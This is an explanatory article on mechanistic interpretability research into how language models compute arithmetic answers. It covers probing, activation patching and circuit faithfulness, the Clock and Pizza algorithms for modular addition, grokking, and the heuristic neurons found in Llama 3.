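# Heuristics and algorithms behind correct language model answers

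## How researchers trace an answer inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights that nobody sets by hand, so a model can complete "226 − 68 =" correctly without anyone knowing how it gets to 158. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to find out how by examining a network's internal computations and altering them to see what changes. They often ask whether correct answers come from a general procedure or from many narrow rules that happen to give the same results on the cases anyone has checked.

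### Why a test score does not settle it

Suppose a program has to name the larger of two numbers, and its examiners test it on three pairs: 7 and 12, 45 and 103, 8 and 260. The program could score 100% by comparing the numbers, by picking the one with more digits (or the first if they have equally many), or by storing the three pairs with their answers. But given 31 and 58, digit counting returns 31 and the stored table returns nothing. The examiners could add pairs of equal length to the test, but only if they realized that length might matter.

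In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to label strings of brackets valid or invalid. They built the training data so that two rules gave the same labels. Under a counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under a nesting rule, each closing bracket must also come after the opening bracket it pairs with. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings like "))((", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings, consistent with the counting rule, while others rejected most of them, consistent with the nesting rule.

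A small group of models did neither. Their answers on the new strings depended only on whether the first bracket was an opening one. They cannot have relied on that shortcut for the original strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. So a single network can apply a sound rule to familiar inputs and a crude one to others. Researchers call inputs drawn the same way as the training data "in-distribution" and inputs that differ systematically from that data "out-of-distribution". The 99% score was in-distribution and did not distinguish the groups.

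### Memorisation, heuristics and algorithms

The three ways of passing the number test lie on a scale from memorisation to algorithm, with a bag of heuristics somewhere between them. Memorisation means storing particular questions with their answers. A heuristic is a narrow rule, such as counting digits, that responds to one pattern in the input and favours some answers, without being correct in general. A bag of heuristics contains many such rules, whose separate contributions add up, in no fixed order, to an answer. An algorithm is one procedure with a short description that gives the right answer for every input in its stated domain. A procedure that adds any two numbers below 500 and fails above that can therefore still be an algorithm for numbers below 500. A large enough bag of heuristics may be right nearly all the time, which makes it hard to tell from an algorithm by testing.

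Researchers draw the line between memorisation and algorithm in different places. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced arithmetic in several models to large numbers of pattern-matching neurons. They place this bag of heuristics midway between memorisation and an algorithm, and regard each rule in it as memorised. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a longer scale, which runs from verbatim fragments of training text through word-sequence statistics and shallow heuristics to compact mechanisms that connect many facts under one principle. They argue that a single model uses several of these at once. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets a stricter standard. In its example, a system that judges whether two symbols are the same must be able to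 fit an open-ended range of symbols, such as arrows or currency signs, to the same template. Li and colleagues doubt that there is a scale at all, since their models clustered around distinct rules. Two research groups can therefore agree on what every neuron does and still disagree about whether the model contains an algorithm.

### The parts of a transformer

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, digits or groups of digits. At each token position the network keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps of a standard layer as follows, where h is the residual stream:

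h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because each step is an addition, the vector after the last layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers added (leaving aside a rescaling step). Researchers can therefore estimate how much each part of the model contributed to an answer.

Attention consists of several heads, and heads move information between positions. At the "=" in "226 − 68 =", one head might copy in information from the position of 226. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Nikankin and colleagues, following earlier work by Mor Geva and co-workers, treat each neuron as a key and a value. The key is a set of weights that determines which inputs activate the neuron. The value is a fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. With activations a₁, a₂ and so on,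 and values v₁, v₂ and so on, the output of the whole MLP is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A neuron in an addition task might, for instance, activate when both operands are odd and have a value that favours even answers.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a formula then converts the logits into probabilities. A single neuron can raise the logit of the token "158" slightly, and many such increases can add up to a confident prediction.

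### Why arithmetic, and how models cut up numbers

Most of this research uses arithmetic because the answers are easy to check and researchers can test every input in a chosen range. Nikankin and colleagues used two operands from 0 to 300, which gives 90,601 prompts for each operator, few enough to record a neuron's activation on all of them and plot the result as a grid. The correct algorithms are also known, so researchers can look for them in the model, though it could instead be using memorised sums or rules of thumb. The task is narrow, however. Researchers generally have the model answer immediately, with no written working, whereas current models usually work through a hard calculation in steps.

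The tokeniser matters a good deal here. Llama 3, a family of open models that Meta released in 2024, has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. The number 347 enters the network as one symbol, which doesn't itself show that the middle digit is 4. The model has to learn from text how 347 relates to 348, and it produces a three-digit answer in one prediction. Mistral and Gemma, open models from Mistral AI and Google, treat every digit as its own token, so they produce an answer one digit at a time, starting with the leading digit.

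Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that group digits into one token. They caution that models that read one digit at a time might lead to other conclusions, because the methods people learn at school depend on separating a number into digits. Models that group digits may still compute digit by digit, though. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) studies models that read numbers of up to three digits as one token. It reports separate groups of MLP neurons for the hundreds, tens and units of the result, and presents them as evidence for something more structured than heuristics.

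### Reading a quantity from the internal state

The methods below need access to a network's activations, which companies seldom give outsiders for their strongest models. Most published findings are about open models that are small by current standards.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal state. They record the residual stream on many prompts, label each recording with that quantity, fit the classifier, and test it on prompts they held back. Nikankin and colleagues did this for the correct answer in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, using a linear probe with one output for each of 1,000 possible answers. The probe was accurate only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards. The answer is evidently available there in a simple form, which narrows the search for the components that produce it.

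The model may not use the information that a probe reads. The information may remain in the residual stream without any later layer using it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with its target. For example, a probe for "the sum is above 300" can do quite well by detecting that the first operand is large. And a probe with hidden layers may compute the sum itself, since a network that receives both operands can learn to add them. Barez and colleagues describe a control for this last problem, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. If a probe can fit random labels almost as well, its success on the real ones means little, and even a large gap shows only that the information is present.

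The logit lens needs no training. A researcher applies the network's output matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a ranking of tokens. Repeating this at each layer shows where the eventual answer reaches the top of the ranking. The same method applied to a single neuron's value shows which answers that neuron promotes. Barez and colleagues point out that middle layers may arrange information differently from the last one, so the lens can miss an answer that is present. The lens also shares the main weakness of probes in that it does not test whether anything in the network depends on the information it reveals.

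### Changing the internal state

Activation patching directly tests whether an answer depends on a component by replacing that component's activity with its activity on another input. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used it to trace how arithmetic answers arise in four models with between 2.8 and 7 billion parameters. For example, a researcher runs the model on "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and saves the activity of every component. The researcher then runs it on "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", but overwrites one component's output with the saved version. If 18 becomes more probable and 32 less so, that component carries something the answer depends on. The researcher repeats this for each component and position, and averages the results over many pairs of prompts.

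In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the components that mattered most were the first MLP at the operand positions and, at the last position, the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention carries the operands and the operator to the last position, where later MLPs produce the answer.

To test whether the late MLPs had a large effect because they carry the result or only because they, too, pass the operands along, the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping in a component that carries operands should still disturb the model, but swapping in one that carries the result should change almost nothing. In GPT-J, the MLPs in the second half of the network at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) when results differed,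 and for 4.4% when they matched. In the other three models, the share fell from 33–43% to 5–8%. The pattern of attention's effect across layers hardly changed. The same late MLPs accounted for only 8.7% when GPT-J had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact, so their role is not simply to output numbers.

This is good evidence about where the answer appears, but patching whole layers cannot reveal how the late MLPs compute a result from two operands. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) later supported the location with a different method. They kept the early layers from doing any input-specific computation, let information reach the last token only in a few middle layers, and forced all remaining computation to happen at that token. Accuracy stayed high on a wide range of mental arithmetic tasks.

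Ablation is a cruder intervention, in which the researcher sets a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures how much accuracy drops. Using the average preserves information common to all the prompts, such as that a number should come next, and removes only what is specific to the current one. If accuracy collapses, the model needed the component. A small drop is harder to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

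Researchers also use ablation in reverse, to test whether a few components are enough. A circuit is a small subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on one task. To evaluate a circuit C, they ablate everything outside it and compute its faithfulness:

F(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is a measure of performance, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit alone 0.9, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. Nikankin and colleagues measured performance by the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit, and found an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four operators. With other measures of performance, faithfulness can exceed 1, when the circuit outperforms the whole model, or fall below 0, so it is a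 share only in a loose sense.

High faithfulness does not prove that a researcher has found a single mechanism, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits for addition and for an unrelated task, remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks use different mechanisms. They then searched for a single circuit using an equal mix of prompts from both tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the circuit found on addition alone, and 0.70 on the box task. A researcher could not tell from these scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms. Similarly, an arithmetic circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 might contain one algorithm or a thousand small rules.

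Nikankin and colleagues also limited their search for the circuit to sums that the model got right, a common practice that reduces noise, so the 0.96 applies only to how the model reaches correct answers.

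## Modular addition by rotation in small transformers

In one well-studied case, researchers found that a trained transformer used a procedure short enough to write in a few lines. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, so the answer is 7. A twelve-hour clock works the same way with 12 in place of 113, so three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

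The network had a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its vocabulary had one token for each number from 0 to 112 and one for the equals sign, so nothing in the input showed that 57 comes after 56. Its input was "a b =", and it output a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained the network on about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

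### Adding numbers by adding angles

The procedure first places each number on a circle. For modulus p, the number a goes at the angle 2πka/p, where 2π is a full turn and k is a whole number called the frequency. At k = 1, counting from 0 to p goes round the circle once, and at k = 2 it goes round twice. The network stores a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle, where w = 2πk/p. This encoding is called a Fourier feature.

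To add two numbers, it is enough to add their angles. A sum that goes past a full turn comes round again, which takes care of the remainder. The network has only the coordinates, however, so it has to combine them with the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c the score

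cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For the right answer, the angle on the left is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, a cosine's maximum. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, so the network can store them in its output weights. The logit for c is the sum of these scores over several frequencies.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. At k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The two identities give

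(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

(−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
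| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer, 2, the highest score here, but 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Adding a second frequency widens the gap, and the runner-up drops from 62% of the winning score to 20%.

### Why 113 numbers need several frequencies

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart. At any single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the runner-up scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. To make the right answer even ten times as probable as the runner-up, the network would have to multiply every score by about 1,500. That would require large weights, which the training method penalised.

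Using several frequencies solves the problem because each one puts different numbers next to each other. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but low at k = 52. The trained network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

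The number of frequencies can grow much more slowly than the modulus. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that with random frequencies, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is very likely to leave a wide gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. The networks they trained closely followed this logarithmic pattern over moduli of very different sizes. Solutions with one frequency exist, but training rarely found them.

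### The evidence for rotation

If the network adds by rotation, its weights and activations should contain waves at a few frequencies and little else. Nanda and colleagues checked this with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. A pattern over 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies. The network's embedding, the table of starting vectors for its tokens, had appreciable strength at only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of five.

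The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits matched the procedure even more closely. Each of the five frequencies has a cosine part and a sine part, so the procedure predicts ten patterns in these weights, and everything outside the ten amounted to less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size. The researchers then measured the MLP's activity along the ten corresponding directions. As the identities require, it followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93–98% of the variation. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the logits across all combinations of a, b and c.

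A formula can fit a network's activity without describing what produces the answers, so the researchers also changed the activity and measured the effect. The full network had a loss (the average penalty for giving the right answer too little probability) of 0.00000024. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. In another test, the researchers replaced the activity of the 433 neurons that a single-frequency formula described well with the formula's values. The loss went up by 3% and accuracy didn't change.

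The researchers wrote down what the components should compute, substituted that for the components, and got the same answers. This is much better evidence than high faithfulness alone.

The identities need products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and the explanation did not fully account for how the network computes them. An attention head can produce them because it multiplies an attention weight, which varies with the two numbers, by information that it copies from their positions. But only two of the four heads worked this way, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two only strengthened the existing waves. The MLP seems to compute the products for the remaining three frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues did not explain how its neurons do this.

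They repeated the analysis on four more networks with the same design. All four added by rotation, but each used its own set of three or four frequencies. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, a paper from 2026, reports that three two-layer transformers trained modulo 53 also learned to rotate, each at different frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced these differences to chance. In the simple two-layer networks they studied, every neuron begins with a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights then grows exponentially faster than the rest, until it is the only one left. Training does not always find a solution that a network can represent, so it also needs explaining why training arrives at waves at all. *Probability-Signature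 Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data, and criticises an earlier theory for assuming them from the start.

### Grokking and progress measures

The network took time to learn to rotate. It soon answered all its training questions correctly, but for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) it got most unseen questions wrong. Then, around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. This sudden, late generalisation is called grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

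Test accuracy barely changes until about epoch 10,000, so Nanda and colleagues looked for earlier signs of change with what they call progress measures. They tested copies of the network saved during training, using the five frequencies of the finished network. For the restricted loss, they kept only those five frequencies in the logits and measured how well the network did. For the excluded loss, they removed the five and tested the network on its training questions. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should hardly hurt a network that memorises but badly hurt one that uses rotation.

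The two measures divide training into three phases:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised. It answered the training questions just as well without the five frequencies.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation circuit formed. Training and test loss stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was depending more and more on rotation for questions it could already answer.
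- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared and test loss dropped sharply.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight slightly during training. Rotation needs smaller weights than storing 3,800 answers, so once the network has both solutions, weight decay favours rotation. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and with enough training data the delay vanished. Barez and colleagues describe a further test of this kind of account. If efficiency determines which solution a network uses, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller dataset, and experiments confirmed that it does. Memorisation also comes first in the account by He and colleagues, but they split what follows into two stages of generalisation.

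At epoch 8,000, a low test score would have suggested that the network had only memorised, although much of a general procedure was already there. The usual worry is the opposite, that test scores make a model look more general than it is. The network had both solutions for thousands of epochs, so it is hard to place at a single point on a scale from memorisation to algorithm. Beckmann and Queloz focus mainly on the final network. They take the replacement of many stored cases by one compact circuit as a sign of what they call principled understanding.

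The progress measures have a weakness as a warning system, since the researchers had to examine the finished network to learn which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that checks all 56 frequencies and takes the largest effect. This version doesn't require knowing which five frequencies the network will use, but it still requires knowing that the network will use waves. The researchers also say they cannot predict when accuracy will jump.

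### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the rotation procedure the Clock algorithm and showed that similar networks can learn a different method. They compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, a standard one and one whose attention they fixed to give a and b equal weight. Fixed attention cannot do the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires, but the second network was just as accurate. They called its method the Pizza algorithm.

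Pizza also begins by placing a and b on a circle, but then it simply averages the two points. By another school identity, their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The part in square brackets is a direction that depends on the sum. The factor in front depends on the difference and sets how far the midpoint is from the centre. When this factor is negative, the midpoint flips to the opposite side. Each sum therefore corresponds to a whole line through the centre, and the midpoints that belong to one answer fill two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

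The network now has half the angle it needs, with a possible flip. It can fix both problems by taking absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t and a flip makes no difference to either term. MLP neurons can produce absolute values easily. In these networks a neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so two neurons with opposite inputs add up to an absolute value. The score for each candidate c is then

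|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. In the example with p = 7, the pairs 1 + 1, 5 + 4, 0 + 2 and 6 + 3 all have the answer 2. With one circle at k = 1, Clock gives them the same scores, while Pizza multiplies those scores by 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. The factor is smallest when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. A Pizza network needs several circles partly for this reason, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

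Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the two procedures apart. In one, they made small changes to the vectors for a and b and compared the effects on a logit. Pizza starts by adding the vectors, so a change to either one should have the same effect, whereas in Clock the effect of changing a depends on b. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 99% and the standard one 33%. They also measured how far the logit of the correct answer depended on a − b. This measure is near 0 if the difference explains everything and near 1 if it explains nothing. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

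A third check cut the embedding down to a few circles. With one circle, the network with fixed attention had 32.8% accuracy, and its mistakes clustered at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4% and the standard network reached 100%.

The researchers also tested intermediate designs that mixed fixed and learned attention in different proportions. Networks with little learned attention mostly showed Pizza and those with more mostly showed Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary and some apparent hybrids. But these comparisons cover only networks whose embeddings form very clean circles, a standard met by 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left these for later work.

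### How hundreds of neurons produce one cosine

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by running every input through it, and their formula with absolute values was only an approximation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the neurons do in networks with fixed attention. Almost every neuron works at one main frequency, and it has a phase φ, a shift that determines where on the circle it responds most strongly. Its effect on the logits is also a wave, with twice that phase. Adding up all the neurons of one frequency approximates an integral:

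∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs once around the circle, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network estimates the integral, which is the area under a curve, by adding up narrow rectangles, one from each neuron. More evenly spread phases give a better estimate. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the error was 3–5%.

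The weights alone also give an upper limit on the error, without running the network on every input. The limit is loose, at 48–70%, but it holds for all inputs, and finding it requires some understanding of what the MLP computes. The account doesn't fit every network equally well. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and in those 100 the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

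Their main network had fixed attention and should have been a pure Pizza network, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. A researcher who looked only at the logits would have taken it for a Clock. The Clock formula fits better because most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at double their main frequency. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together (on the clock face, 1 and 7 both land on 2), so the extra wave helps where Pizza is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles of this kind but thought they played little part in the final predictions.

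He and colleagues found much the same arrangement in their two-layer networks and describe it as majority voting. Each neuron gives a noisy and biased signal, but the noise cancels across neurons because their phases are spread evenly. A single neuron looks a lot like a heuristic, and only the arrangement of all the neurons has a short description that covers every input. Finding many narrow neurons in a model therefore does not rule out an algorithm.

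### One algorithm or two

Two papers with several authors in common argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same method. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network picks the number that appears in every set. They liken the differences between networks to those between implementations of one search algorithm that store the list of places to visit in different data structures.

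The two procedures do match at this level of description, but so would any method that combines evidence from several circles. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, about the computation itself. If a network used Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it, the inputs to its MLP neurons at one frequency should trace out a circle, because the sum would already be represented as an angle. In Pizza they should fill a disc, because midpoints can be at any distance from the centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and found a disc in both. They got similar results from hundreds of their own networks, and concluded that the original Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

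This fits the gap in the original analysis, where attention did the multiplying for only two of five frequencies. But I would not conclude that the two kinds of network are identical, because the paper's measurements show a difference.

Networks with learned attention still score lower on the test that makes small changes to a and b. A few of their neurons also respond directly to the sum, which requires some multiplication, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a weak source of multiplication. Clock remains the standard description in newer work. For example, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) builds a multilingual version of the task on Clock.

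The dispute matters less for whether the models use heuristics or an algorithm, because Clock and Pizza, with enough circles, are both short procedures that give the right answer for every pair of numbers in the range.

### What the clean case leaves out

Researchers could be this thorough because the network was tiny and trained only on this task. It trained on the same roughly 3,800 questions 40,000 times, under strong pressure to keep its weights small. A pretrained language model learns arithmetic from scattered examples, alongside everything else in its training text, and its training puts much less pressure on it to discard a rule that works most of the time. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* adds that researchers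 had to guess the mechanism before they could test for it.

The approach extends to some related tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies it to multiplication modulo a prime, where every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and the exponents can be placed on a circle too. But this is another small, closed task with a known mathematical structure.

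There were only 12,769 possible questions, so the researchers could also check every claim against every input, which is impossible for a model that accepts arbitrary text. The network had not seen 70% of the questions during training, but they were in-distribution because the researchers had split the pairs at random. Nobody could test it on numbers above 112 because it had no tokens for them. Ordinary addition has no upper limit, and 5 and 118 are the same point on a circle that repeats every 113 steps. A language model that adds by rotation therefore needs some other way to distinguish 5 from 118.

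## Arithmetic by many pattern-matching neurons

A pretrained language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and its sums don't wrap around at 113. Nikankin and colleagues studied the internals of four such models without giving them extra training on arithmetic: the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, GPT-J, and Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They found evidence for a bag of heuristics in each model. Their fullest results are for Llama 3 8B, and their running example is "226 − 68 =", with the answer 158.

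### From the prompt to the equals sign

Llama 3 8B reads this prompt as four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. It predicts the answer at the equals sign, so information about the other three tokens must reach that position. To find the components that matter, the researchers used activation patching on 100 prompts for each of the four basic operators (division ignores the remainder). They kept another 100 prompts per operator to evaluate the circuit. The prompts contained no solved examples, because a model might need extra components to use them.

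In each test, they patched one component with its activity on a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =" for "226 − 68 =". Let r be the right answer, 158, and r′ the answer to the other prompt, 38. The effect of the swap is

E = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the same probability after it. Suppose a swap raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 5% and lowers that of 158 from 80% to 40%. The first fraction is then 4, the second is 1, and the effect is 2.5. If the component plays no part in the answer, both fractions are 0.

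Three attention heads were important for every operator. A head in layer 2 copies the operator to the last position, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 16 copies the first. When the researchers blocked any earlier attention into the positions these heads read from, the circuit worked as well as before, so each head carries information about only one token. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, including these three. Multiplication needs 20, and even then its circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.90, the lowest of the four operators, which average 0.96.

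Before a head copies a number, the first MLP adds information about the number's size and digits. One neuron there activates for numbers above 100, another for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170. In the running example, the first neuron should be active at 226 and the second at 68. Later layers therefore receive this information even though 226 enters the model as one symbol. About 1% of the first MLP's neurons are enough for the circuit to work.

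A probe can first read the answer at layer 16, and after that layer the circuit for subtraction contains only MLPs. So the MLPs in the second half of the network must do most of the computation that turns 226 and 68 into 158.

### A small share of the neurons

The researchers next patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time, and few had a large effect. They then kept the 200 neurons with the largest average effect in each layer (roughly 1.5%) and set the others to their average activity. The circuit still reached high faithfulness. This leaves 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operator, which is too few to store each sum in its own neuron, since there are 90,601 additions with operands up to 300.

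The important neurons differ between operators, so Nikankin and colleagues treat the model as having four circuits at this level. They write that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, but their overlap figures suggest a smaller share. On average, 54% of the neurons important to either of two operators are important to both. With 3,200 important neurons per operator, two operators share about 2,240, so only about 30% of one operator's neurons are missing from the other's set. Addition and subtraction, for example, could share many of their important neurons.

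### What the neurons respond to

The researchers plotted each neuron's activity at the equals sign as a grid of operand pairs, and many of the grids show clear stripes, bands or lattices. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is highly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, which includes 226 − 68. From grids like this one, the researchers drew up a list of heuristic types:

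| Type | The neuron activates when | Example in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Operand range | an operand is in some interval | first operand from 0 to 50 (addition, layer 16) |
| Result range | the result is in some interval | result from 150 to 180 (subtraction, layer 24) |
| Remainder | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | result divisible by 8 (subtraction, layer 29) |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | tens digit of the result is 6 (addition, layer 31) |
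| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | 0 as the favoured answer (subtraction, layer 30) |
| Multiple results | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 (layer 24) |

The researchers also applied the logit lens to the neurons' value vectors and found two groups. One group implements direct heuristics, in which a neuron responds to a combination of both operands and its value vector promotes answers that fit. For example, the ten numbers most promoted by the neuron for results divisible by 8 are 192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608 and 768. These are all multiples of 16 as well as 8, so "divisible by 8" may be only an approximate description of this neuron.

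In an indirect heuristic, the neuron responds to one operand, and its value vector often has no obvious connection to the answer. For instance, the layer-16 neuron that responds to small first operands most strongly promotes 922, 169 and 322, which are unlikely answers when the first operand is small. Nikankin and colleagues think neurons like this write information into the residual stream for later layers to use.

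### Matching neurons to heuristics

There were 3,200 neurons per operator, so the researchers assigned types automatically by comparing two lists of prompts. For example, 4,216 subtraction prompts fit the heuristic "the result is between 150 and 180" when operands range from 0 to 300 and results can't be negative. To test a neuron for this heuristic, the researchers listed these prompts and the 4,216 prompts on which the neuron was most active. If at least 60% of the first list (2,530 prompts) was also on the second, they gave the neuron that label.

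For direct heuristics, the rule ranks prompts by the neuron's activity multiplied by the logit that its value vector gives to the right answer. The second list therefore contains the prompts on which the neuron helps most, rather than those on which it is most active.

A neuron can get several labels, and the labels are approximate. The rule tries only ranges of certain lengths and starting points, so a neuron that responds to operands from 105 to 205 would be labeled as responding to 100 to 200. Because there is no independent record of what each neuron does, the researchers had to choose the threshold by estimating by hand how many false matches and misses each value would produce.

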